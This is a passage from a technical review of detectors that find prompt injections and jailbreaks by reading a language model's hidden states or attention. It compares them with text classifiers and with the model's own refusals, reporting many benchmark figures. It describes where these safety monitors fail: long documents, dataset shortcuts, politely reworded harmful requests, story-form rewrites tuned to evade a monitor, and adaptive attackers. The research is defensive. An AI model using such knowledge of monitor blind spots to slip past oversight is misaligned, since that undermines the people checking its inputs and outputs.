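| PIShield | 0.3% | 1% | 1% |
| TaskTracker | 2% | 79% | 32% |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 99% | 55% |
| Prompt Guard (text classifier) | 44% | 34% | 9% |
| PIGuard (text classifier) | 1% | 0% | 70% |

TaskTracker was originally trained on short paragraphs, which may explain why it flagged most long documents. PIShield shows that a probe can work well without comparing activations to those from before the model read the document. However, PIShield was trained on documents of up to 10,000 words, so its advantage over TaskTracker doesn't prove that the comparison is useless.

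PIShield looks for any instruction in the document, so it may flag legitimate ones, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem for one kind of attack, by looking for prompts that are hidden from people who view the document. Honest authors have little reason to include these. But this method wouldn't catch a visible attack like Nate's email.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used linear probes without subtraction, but on agents that work through many steps. They recorded the hidden state just before each of the agent's turns and trained the probe to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection. Their eight models ranged from 2 billion parameters to the 2.8 trillion of Kimi-K3. On tasks, attacks and agent instructions that were all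 absent from training, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues chose the best layer on the same test data. A probe on Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks.

Small experiments can make a probe look more reliable than it is. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a probe, trained on 48 runs, for agents that operate a computer. Its AUROC was 0.998 for separating visible injections from clean steps, but 0.489, about chance, for separating them from a scrambled control. The probe had evidently learned something other than the meaning of the instructions. Dong and colleagues saw signs of similar shortcuts when they trained on few examples, and found that larger training sets narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.

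### Following the model's attention

Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. *Attention Tracker* (2024) uses the fact that, in some heads, an injection pulls attention away from the user's request. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give the score for one head as

focus = attention to request / (attention to request + attention to document)

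measured from the last token. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the request and 0.1 to the document, the focus is 0.75. If an injection reverses those figures, it falls to 0.25. The detector averages the focus over heads where clean and poisoned examples were far apart in a small synthetic dataset, and flags low scores.

Kawasaki and Lee tested this on five models. The average AUROC was 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents doing tasks such as banking. AgentDojo's tool results are much longer, and a long document can probably draw attention away from the request even if it contains no injection. That would also explain why the detector wrongly flagged nearly all the long documents in Zou and colleagues' tests.

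Another problem was that, in one model, 42% of the heads paid more attention to the request when an AgentDojo document contained an attack, the opposite of what the detector relies on. Kawasaki and Lee therefore trained a linear classifier that could give each head its own positive or negative weight. The average AUROC on AgentDojo rose to 0.94 when they trained the classifier on other AgentDojo examples, but stayed between 0.62 and 0.65 when they trained it on other data. These figures are rough because they had only 51 AgentDojo examples.

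Kawasaki and Lee also trained ordinary probes on hidden states, but these probes transferred even less well, with an average AUROC of 0.58 when the training and test data came from different datasets. This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues' results, but Kawasaki and Lee used only the last layer and much less varied training data. Zou and colleagues also found that the last layer wasn't the best.

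### Noticing an injection and obeying it

A document can contain an injection that the model ignores. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five detectors to the same prompts and measured how well each separated harmless documents from attacks that the model obeyed and from attacks that it didn't. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B:

| What the detector measures | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
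|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of attention to the document (Attention Tracker) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure to an injection (Dong and colleagues' probe) | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Resemblance of the document to system instructions | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Concepts related to attacks | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Presence of an instruction (PIShield) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

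PIShield was much better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise and reject a blatant injection. But to follow an injection, the model has to use the document's text when it forms its reply, which is closer to what Attention Tracker measures.

The obeyed attacks may also have differed in wording. Gupta and Tembey had strengthened 234 of the 569 that worked on Gemma, for example by adding a sentence that told the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling one. But they had strengthened only 53 of the 800 that worked on Qwen, and the pattern was the same, so wording can't be the whole explanation.

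A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had met an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47% of those turns, the model mentioned the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action.

When their probe's score passed 0.5, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions. This cut the success rate of a set of difficult attacks on Qwen3-8B from 47% to 3%. Adding the warning at every turn worked about as well against attacks, but the model then completed only 54% of ordinary tasks, compared with 69% when the warning was added only for scores above 0.5.

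## Do activation probes beat checks that read the text?

Probes on a language model's hidden states often separate attacks from harmless prompts well, but a simpler check might do just as well. Testing whether hidden states reveal more than outputs requires comparing a probe with a classifier that reads the model's reply, or with the model's own refusals. Few studies do this. Most compare the probe with a text classifier that reads the prompt. If the probe does better, the attacked model's hidden states were more useful than the text classifier's own internal representations of the same prompt, but the reply might still have revealed the attack. The published comparisons therefore provide much less evidence that hidden states beat outputs than their number suggests.

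A probe could beat a text classifier by being more accurate, by matching its accuracy with less compute, or by being better at catching attacks unlike those in its training data. There is strong evidence that probes use less compute but weak evidence that they are more accurate, and the results on new attacks are mixed.

*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, made an early case for probes. It reports that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and generalisation, and held up better against attackers.

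### Reusing the model's own computation

Anthropic protects its Claude models with separately trained classifiers. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's traffic adds about 25% to the computation required. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for detectors that need less computation because they reuse what the main model has already computed (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025).

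The researchers trained every detector on the same set of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about making biological weapons. The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get a harmful answer from Claude. The harmless test prompts included many that merely sound dangerous. The researchers compared the probes with text classifiers made from smaller models of the same family, Claude 3 Sonnet. All the detectors took only the prompt as input.

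| Detector | Extra computing, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than a text classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between text classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on a question added after the prompt | 3% | About the same as the moving-average probe |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | Slightly better than a text classifier costing 25% |

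Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so some of these costs are only illustrative. The performance column summarises how many attacks each detector caught at false alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters most for a detector in use.

None of the probes was more accurate than the larger text classifiers. The moving-average probe did at least as well as a text classifier that used about 20 times as much compute, so the study supports the claim that probes can be as accurate with less compute. The retrained layer did better still, but it isn't strictly a probe. Cunningham and colleagues note that developers could train small text classifiers on much more data, which might make them the better choice.

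### How large the saving is

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimated the cost of a probe from the number of arithmetic operations. A language model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations for each token it reads. Their probe on Llama-3.3-70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers, needs 2 × 8,192 = 16,384. For a conversation of 1,000 tokens, the totals are:

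| Detector | Operations |
|---|---|
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 16 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a separate classifier | 16 trillion |
| Llama-3.3-70B as a separate classifier | 141 trillion |

The probe therefore uses about a millionth as much compute as even the smaller of these two models. This assumes that Llama-3.3-70B is already processing the conversation to answer the user. An operator who has to run a second model just to get hidden states, as the organisers of the email injection contest did for GPT-4o-mini, loses nearly all of that saving.

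McKenzie and colleagues used probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations rather than attacks. In these conversations, such as those about medical treatment, the model's answer could do serious harm. They trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and prompts written to provoke harmful replies. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Some of these models were only given instructions, while others were fine-tuned on the same examples as the probes.

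The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest models, which were only given instructions, scored higher. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues thought neither was good enough to act on without a further check.

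Adding 32 labelled examples from the target dataset noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook Llama-3.3-70B. But the language models didn't get the extra examples, so this doesn't show that probes learn more from them than language models do.

Whether a probe beats an instructed model also depends on the instructions. McKenzie and colleagues mention that in Tillman and Mossing's work, probes on GPT-4o did beat prompting. They think the results differ partly because they worked harder on their own prompts, and partly because Tillman and Mossing's training data were closer to the test data. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a language model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect prompt injections depending on which of four versions of the instructions it was given, with false alarm rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. A researcher who tried only one version might conclude that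 a probe was far better.

### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from legitimate requests because security engineers ask many of the same questions as attackers. They trained probes on a middle layer's hidden states, using 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro to classify the prompts.

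A single weighted error combined the error rates on nine test sets. False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, misses 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic had the largest weight because attacks are very rare, so even a small false alarm rate would affect many honest users.

| Detector | Weighted error | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
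|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13.4% | 0.2% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 2.38% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Rolling probe (highest average over ten tokens) | 2.64% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 6.18% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
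| Linear probe, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.7% | 13.6% |

The long prompts contained whole collections of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages over so much text misses almost every attack. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better unless its training data included long prompts, which made training take 22 times as much compute. The rolling probe avoided most of the problem after training only on short prompts.

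The moving-average probe, which did well in Anthropic's tests, had the highest weighted error in this table. It caught long attacks but also flagged 14% of long harmless prompts and 75% of long-running harmless conversations about security. These results may understate what a linear probe can do, because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training procedure for larger probes. Even so, a probe design that works on one company's prompts can evidently fail on another's.

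In the paper's main results, the language models Flash and Pro were more accurate than every probe, although the paper states at one point that a probe outperformed all the language models. Under an earlier weighting, which gave misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, the two best probes had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash.

The ranking therefore depends on how much a missed attack matters to the operator. Kramár and colleagues also reset the probes' thresholds to suit each set of weights, which they couldn't do for the language models' yes-or-no answers. This gave the probes an advantage in the comparison, but they would have the same advantage in use. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, so the safest reading is that the best probes were about as accurate as Flash and Pro. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

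The probes were meant to protect Flash, so Flash's own classifications are an especially useful comparison. Flash did at least as well as a probe, even though the probes had labelled examples and Flash had only instructions. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B also did better than the probes on its own hidden states. In the spoofing tests, however, vision-language models asked about fake faces often did far worse than a probe on the same kind of encoder. If a model can already recognise the problem when asked, the main reason to probe it is to save the computation needed to ask.

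Kramár and colleagues also tried consulting a language model only when the probe was unsure. Their system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper one, and sends anything in between to the language model. A combination of a probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when Flash judged about 8% of the prompts. The margins of error were again wide, so the saving is more certain than the reduction in error.

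### Attacks unlike the training data

The probes for Gemini had no jailbreaks in their training data, but the test data included two kinds. One applied publicly known jailbreaks to harmful requests. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as parts of a story. The table also shows conversations that begin innocently and gradually turn into a request for an attack, a few of which were in the training data:

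| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Stories missed | Gradual attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 20.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.6% | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Rolling probe | 2.4% | 42.5% | 26.3% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 70.5% | 47.6% | 63.3% |

The rolling probe was better than the language models at catching known jailbreaks but missed twice as many stories as Flash did. The probe may have done better on known jailbreaks because many of them only add something to the request, while a story changes its whole text.

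*When Benchmarks Lie* also found that the better method depended on the type of attack. It compared a probe with Llama Guard, a text classifier from Meta, on about 105,000 prompts. At similar false alarm rates (3.7% for the probe and 3.0% for Llama Guard), the probe's detection rate was 31 percentage points higher on jailbreaks and 26 points higher on indirect prompt injections. But Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests, while the probe caught only 65%. Meta trained Llama Guard to recognise harmful requests, so its poor results on injections are weak evidence of how well a suitable text classifier could do. But two classifiers made for prompt injections did no better. One missed 92% of the indirect injections, and the other flagged 82% of harmless prompts.

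An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if the model will answer a politely worded request. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) rewrote 647 harmful requests so that they only implied their aim. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, answered 340 of the rewritten requests at least once in eight attempts. It had answered only 12 when the requests were blunt.

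Karne then tested four text classifiers and three detectors that read Gemma's hidden states. One of the three was Latent Guard, which measures whether a prompt's hidden states are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones. Each detector's threshold allowed it to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. These are the results for the indirect requests:

| Detector | AUROC, all requests | Caught, of those Gemma refused | Caught, of those Gemma answered |
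|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| Latent Guard (hidden states) | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |
| Attention probe (hidden states) | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe (hidden states) | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |

The two probes have a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard, but gpt-oss-safeguard caught about two and a half times as many of the requests that Gemma answered, which are the only ones where a detector makes a difference. The probes mostly caught requests that Gemma would have refused anyway. The methods also use unequal resources, since gpt-oss-safeguard is a separate model with 120 billion parameters, while the probes were trained on only 3,000 labelled prompts.

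Most of these attacks were not designed to fool the probe. The human testers whose prompts Anthropic used, for example, were attacking newer Claude models and knew nothing about the detectors in the study. The stories in the Gemini tests are an exception. Kramár and colleagues tuned the instructions for writing them both to get past a monitor and to draw a harmful reply. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse than text classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model being attacked. Attackers who know about a defence and adapt to it have got past most of the defences researchers have tested, whether those defences read text or hidden states.

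### Compared with the reply

Khatri and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons of probes and text classifiers on replies. Their probe had an F1 score of 83% on BeaverTails, which labels whether a reply is harmful, compared with 84% for WildGuard, 87% for MD-Judge and 72% for LlamaGuard2. WildGuard and MD-Judge each have about 7 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the probe, so the probe again achieved similar accuracy with less computation. The comparison doesn't test whether hidden states reveal an attack that the reply conceals, because the probe was judging the reply too.

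### Compared with the model's own refusal

A model can refuse harmful requests without a probe, so a probe is useful only if it catches harmful requests that the model would answer. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) treated refusal as a harm detector. They used 15 open models and 2,248 misleadingly worded prompts. Some were harmful requests reworded to sound legitimate, and others were harmless requests that sounded violent or were placed inside a jailbreak.

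For each model, they set every detector's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically 4.5%. They then counted the harmful prompts that each one caught. The simplest rival was a classifier that looks only at which words and word pairs a prompt contains. Another used embeddings from a small model that summarises sentences. These are the medians across the 15 models:

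| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Word classifier | 23.9% |
| Latent Guard, end of the request | 24.1% |
| Linear probe, end of the request | 31.5% |
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |

At the end of the request, the linear probe did no better than refusal or the sentence embeddings. Its one clear advantage over the embeddings was on requests that came with a persuasive justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. This advantage appeared only after training on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts.

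*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that probes beat text-only classifiers, but by less on new data. On XSTest, which the probes were trained on, their AUROCs were between 0.88 and 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier.

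Latent Guard did much better when it read the last token before the reply. It beat refusal in 12 of the 15 models and did clearly worse in none. At that token, though, the model's hidden states also reflect whether it is about to refuse, so Mishra and colleagues tested whether the detector was measuring the prompt's harmfulness or the model's decision about refusing.

They took two models, A and B, and kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered. On these prompts, let π_A be the AUROC with which the detector on A predicts A's refusals, and π_B the same for B. They then calculated

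Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both detectors measured only the prompt, and in the same way, they would rank the prompts identically. Because A refuses exactly the prompts that B answers, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would then mean 0.3 for B, and Π would be 0. If each detector instead tracked its own model's decision with an AUROC of 0.7, Π would be 0.4.

At the end of the request, Π was between 0.05 and 0.15 for all 19 detectors tested. Just before the reply, it was 0.42 for Latent Guard. Across both positions, every detector that clearly beat refusal had a Π of at least 0.25. The successful detectors were therefore mostly measuring the model's decision whether to refuse, in finer detail than a yes or no. This can give an operator an early warning and an adjustable threshold, but it isn't an independent check. As with HiddenDetect's refusal signal, a prompt that stops the model from refusing is likely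 to lower the score too.

Some of the gain over refusal also came from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals. They searched each reply for stock phrases such as apologies, which misses refusals worded differently. A check of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that the search had missed. A text classifier that read the whole reply would probably have been harder to beat.

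The detectors did flag some requests that the models answered in full, so the gain didn't come entirely from how the results were counted. Mishra and colleagues tested only single token positions on models with up to 32 billion parameters. A probe that combines evidence from the whole prompt, like the ones for Gemini, might do better compared with refusal, but Kramár and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

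## Do jailbreak probes detect harmful intent or only surface patterns?

A probe can do well in training by detecting anything that separates its harmful examples from its harmless ones, such as length or format. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, one for harm and one for whether the prompt is a question, and the second showed up three times as strongly. All the harmful training prompts are questions, and all the harmless ones are instructions. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the number it multiplies, so question form ends up with three times the weight of harm:

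| Prompt | Harm | Question form | Score with weights of 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question (training) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Harmless instruction (training) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful instruction (new) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless question (new) | 0 | 3 | 9 |

A threshold of 5 classifies every training prompt correctly. On the new prompts, it misses the harmful instruction and flags the harmless question.

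### Near-perfect scores that vanish on new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found much the same thing in real models. They trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state in seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On other prompts from the same collections, accuracy was always above 98%. They then tried three new collections, the harmless Dolly and the harmful HarmBench and AdvBench:

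| Model | Harmful training prompts | Dolly flagged | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
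| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

A badly placed threshold could explain some of the misses, but not the ForbiddenQuestions rows, where the probes flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones. The probes may have learned roughly what the toy probe did. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench, HarmBench and Alpaca contain mostly instructions.

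Reading the first or middle layer instead of the last didn't solve the problem. The model's safety training also made little difference, since probes on models without it did about as badly.

### Changing the content but keeping the sentence

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded some of them to avoid the original sentence pattern, the probes flagged at most 17% of those.

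The probes were therefore responding largely to how a request was phrased. But their training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, so training did little to prevent this. Wang and colleagues also reworded only the harmless versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes would still flag a harmful request after similar rewording.

Individual words also affected the probes. They flagged 40–80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

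A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84–100% accurate on the familiar collections and usually above 95%. A probe's high accuracy on these collections is therefore weak evidence that it has detected harm. However, the classifier's accuracy doesn't prove that the probes used the same words it did.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models were right at least 96.5% of the time, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. Their answers identified harm that the probes missed, which is the reverse of the spoofing results, where the encoder held evidence that the model's answers didn't reflect. However, the instruction to judge safety also changes the hidden states, so the evidence may have been harder to read when the model received the prompt alone.

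### Recognising the dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* measures the problem on a larger scale, with prompts from 18 datasets. Many of these datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. A classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the hidden state with 89% accuracy. Face images had similarly clustered by dataset in the spoofing tests.

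A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. The probes had learned something that carried over to new datasets, but much less than the usual same-dataset test suggests.

The paper also estimates how many of a probe's features are shortcuts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For each feature it calculates

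retention = lowest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

where i runs over the datasets. For example, a feature that detects email formatting might have a weight of −2.0 because all the Enron emails in the training data are harmless. If the weight shrinks to −0.2 without those emails, the feature's retention is at most 0.1. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts, depending on the model.

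The gap remained after common remedies such as balancing the two classes, giving some examples more weight, and removing the directions in the hidden state that identify the dataset. Those directions partly overlap with the ones that signal an attack, which may be why removing them didn't help.

### Probes can detect more than wording

Some probes respond to what a prompt means. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests about biological weapons, then disguised the requests with five ciphers that the model couldn't read. On these requests, the probes' AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67. They then fine-tuned the model to read each cipher but left the probes unchanged. The AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, although the text contained none of the words or letter patterns the probes had trained on. Probes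 trained only on English also had an AUROC above 0.99 in other languages.

These probes must have used information that the model had decoded, but that information could have been the request's topic rather than its purpose. Testing whether the probes detect purpose requires harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.

### Same topic, different purpose

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, ran this test with 450 matched pairs. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed each pair to check that one request was harmful, the other was legitimate, and both had the same topic and a similar form. The real pairs are private because some contain dangerous instructions. In mild terms, a pair about malware might look like this:

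- **Harmful:** "Explain how to change this virus so that it gets into another company's computers."
- **Harmless:** "Explain how this virus got into our company's computers so that we can remove it."

The probes had trained on nothing like these pairs. For each of five models, Schwarz calculated the average difference between the hidden states of 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca ones, and scored new requests along that direction. Each threshold was low enough to catch about 95% of another batch of AdvBench requests. The broad test compared more AdvBench requests with harmless ones from XSTest. These are the results for that test and for the main group of 70 pairs:

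| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | Harmful requests caught | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 69% |

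At the same thresholds, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so an operator who checked only XSTest would have thought the false alarm problem was solved. Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged 40–80% of those prompts. A probe's result on XSTest therefore depends heavily on how the probe was built, and it is a poor guide to how often the probe will flag other harmless requests.

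The other three groups of pairs gave similar results. Schwarz also tried three other kinds of classifier with the same training data, including small neural networks. On the main group, these classifiers blocked 0–21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones.

Schwarz was the only person to review the pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, also labelled all 900 requests separately and agreed with 94% of Schwarz's labels. Leaving out the pairs with disputed labels barely changed the results. But when shown both requests together, the model rated their form as similar only 72% of the time, so the matching was far from perfect.

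### How the order can be right and the threshold wrong

In most pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner. Four made-up scores show why this isn't enough:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 7 |
| Fake reviews | 5 | 3 |

In both pairs, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one. But AUROC also compares requests from different pairs, and the harmless request about malware (7) scores higher than the harmful request about fake reviews (5). The harmful request scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75.

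A detector has to use one threshold for everything:

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 6 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| 8 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

If everyday requests score close to 0, a threshold of 2 will perform very well in a broad test but block every legitimate question about malware. The best thresholds, 4 and 8, each have an average error of 25%. Schwarz found a similar average error (ACER) of 23–33% with the real probes, even after setting the threshold on some of the matched pairs and testing on the rest.

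In this example, the topic affects the score more than the purpose does. Comparing two requests on the same topic cancels the topic's effect, much as a morph detector can use a trusted live photo to cancel the traveller's own features. But a chatbot's operator receives each request without a harmless version to compare it with. A single adjustment can correct for a new camera that shifts every spoof score by the same amount, but not for topics, because each topic shifts the scores differently.

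### Do text classifiers have the same fault?

Simple text classifiers also score lower on the matched pairs, where they do worse than the probes. Schwarz trained two on the same AdvBench and Alpaca requests, one using words and word pairs and the other using short sequences of characters. Their AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the 70 matched pairs, barely better than guessing. The probes scored 0.701–0.860 on those pairs, which shows that classifiers trained on hidden states generalized better than those trained on these surface features.

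Strong language models that read the text did much better. GPT-5.6 Sol's labels matched Schwarz's for 97% of the harmful requests and 91% of the harmless ones. This was a check on the labels rather than a test of a detector, and the model was given written criteria, but it suggests that the text alone is usually enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Schwarz also showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from each of 151 pairs and asked which would be more harmful to fulfil. It chose correctly in 144 pairs, whichever request came first. A probe on the same model's hidden states ranked the requests correctly in 132 pairs. Asking the model therefore worked better than probing it, but the model could compare the two requests directly, while the probe scored them one at a time.

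Schwarz reports no results for purpose-built text classifiers such as Llama Guard, and no other study covered here tests them on these pairs, so it is unknown whether they would also block most of the matched harmless requests. Evidence from other tests suggests they might have a similar weakness. He and colleagues wrote 448 innocent prompts, such as crossword clues and requests to correct a typo, that contained words associated with biological weapons. Every probe did worse on these prompts than on the usual test data, and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse by a similar amount.

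*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes and text classifiers can tell when a company's conduct breaks a written rule. For example, keeping personal data for 400 days breaks a rule to delete it within 90. The detectors flagged such cases about equally well when the researchers deleted the rule or replaced it with another. Some of the text classifiers never receive the rule, so changing it couldn't affect them. One that does receive it identified the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but rarely changed its verdict when that clause was replaced with a permissive one. Only step-by-step reasoning avoided the problem. These were regulatory cases, not jailbreaks, but they show that a detector can still react to a suspicious-looking scenario when it reads text instead of hidden states.

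### Attempts at repair

The most direct fix is to train on matched pairs. Schwarz trained classifiers this way on the hidden states of three models. On pairs the classifiers hadn't seen, their AUROC was 0.980–0.995 and their average error was 4–11%. On two other groups of pairs, their AUROC was 0.930–0.982. The hidden states therefore did contain information that distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic, but the original probes hadn't learned to use it.

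But text-only classifiers trained on the pairs also did well, with AUROCs of 0.91–0.96, and adding an activation-based score to a text-only classifier didn't improve it. The generated requests probably contain telltale words, so some of the success may come from a new shortcut. The first version of *The Entanglement Wall*, posted in July 2026, reports that classifiers trained on pairs blocked 80–100% of the harmless prompts in XSTest when their threshold was set to catch 95% of the harmful requests.

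Training on broader data helped, even without matched pairs. Schwarz collected 4,082 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories and used about 3,000 of them to fit two probes that, like the Mahalanobis distance, account for normal variation in the hidden states. With thresholds set on separate requests from the same collection, the probes caught 87–97% of the harmful requests in the main group of pairs and blocked 13–26% of the harmless ones. In the other groups, they blocked only 5–14% of the harmless requests but caught as few as 56% of the harmful ones. These figures may be optimistic because Schwarz chose the two methods after seeing that they ranked the pairs well.

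He and colleagues changed how a probe combines its evidence. Their training data label a whole conversation as harmful or harmless without marking which words make it so. If training gives most weight to the highest-scoring passage, the probe can learn that one dangerous-sounding word is enough. Their method, SC-TopK, averages the token scores over every stretch of 16 tokens and then uses

score = average of the eight highest-scoring stretches

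It also penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations, which discourages isolated spikes.

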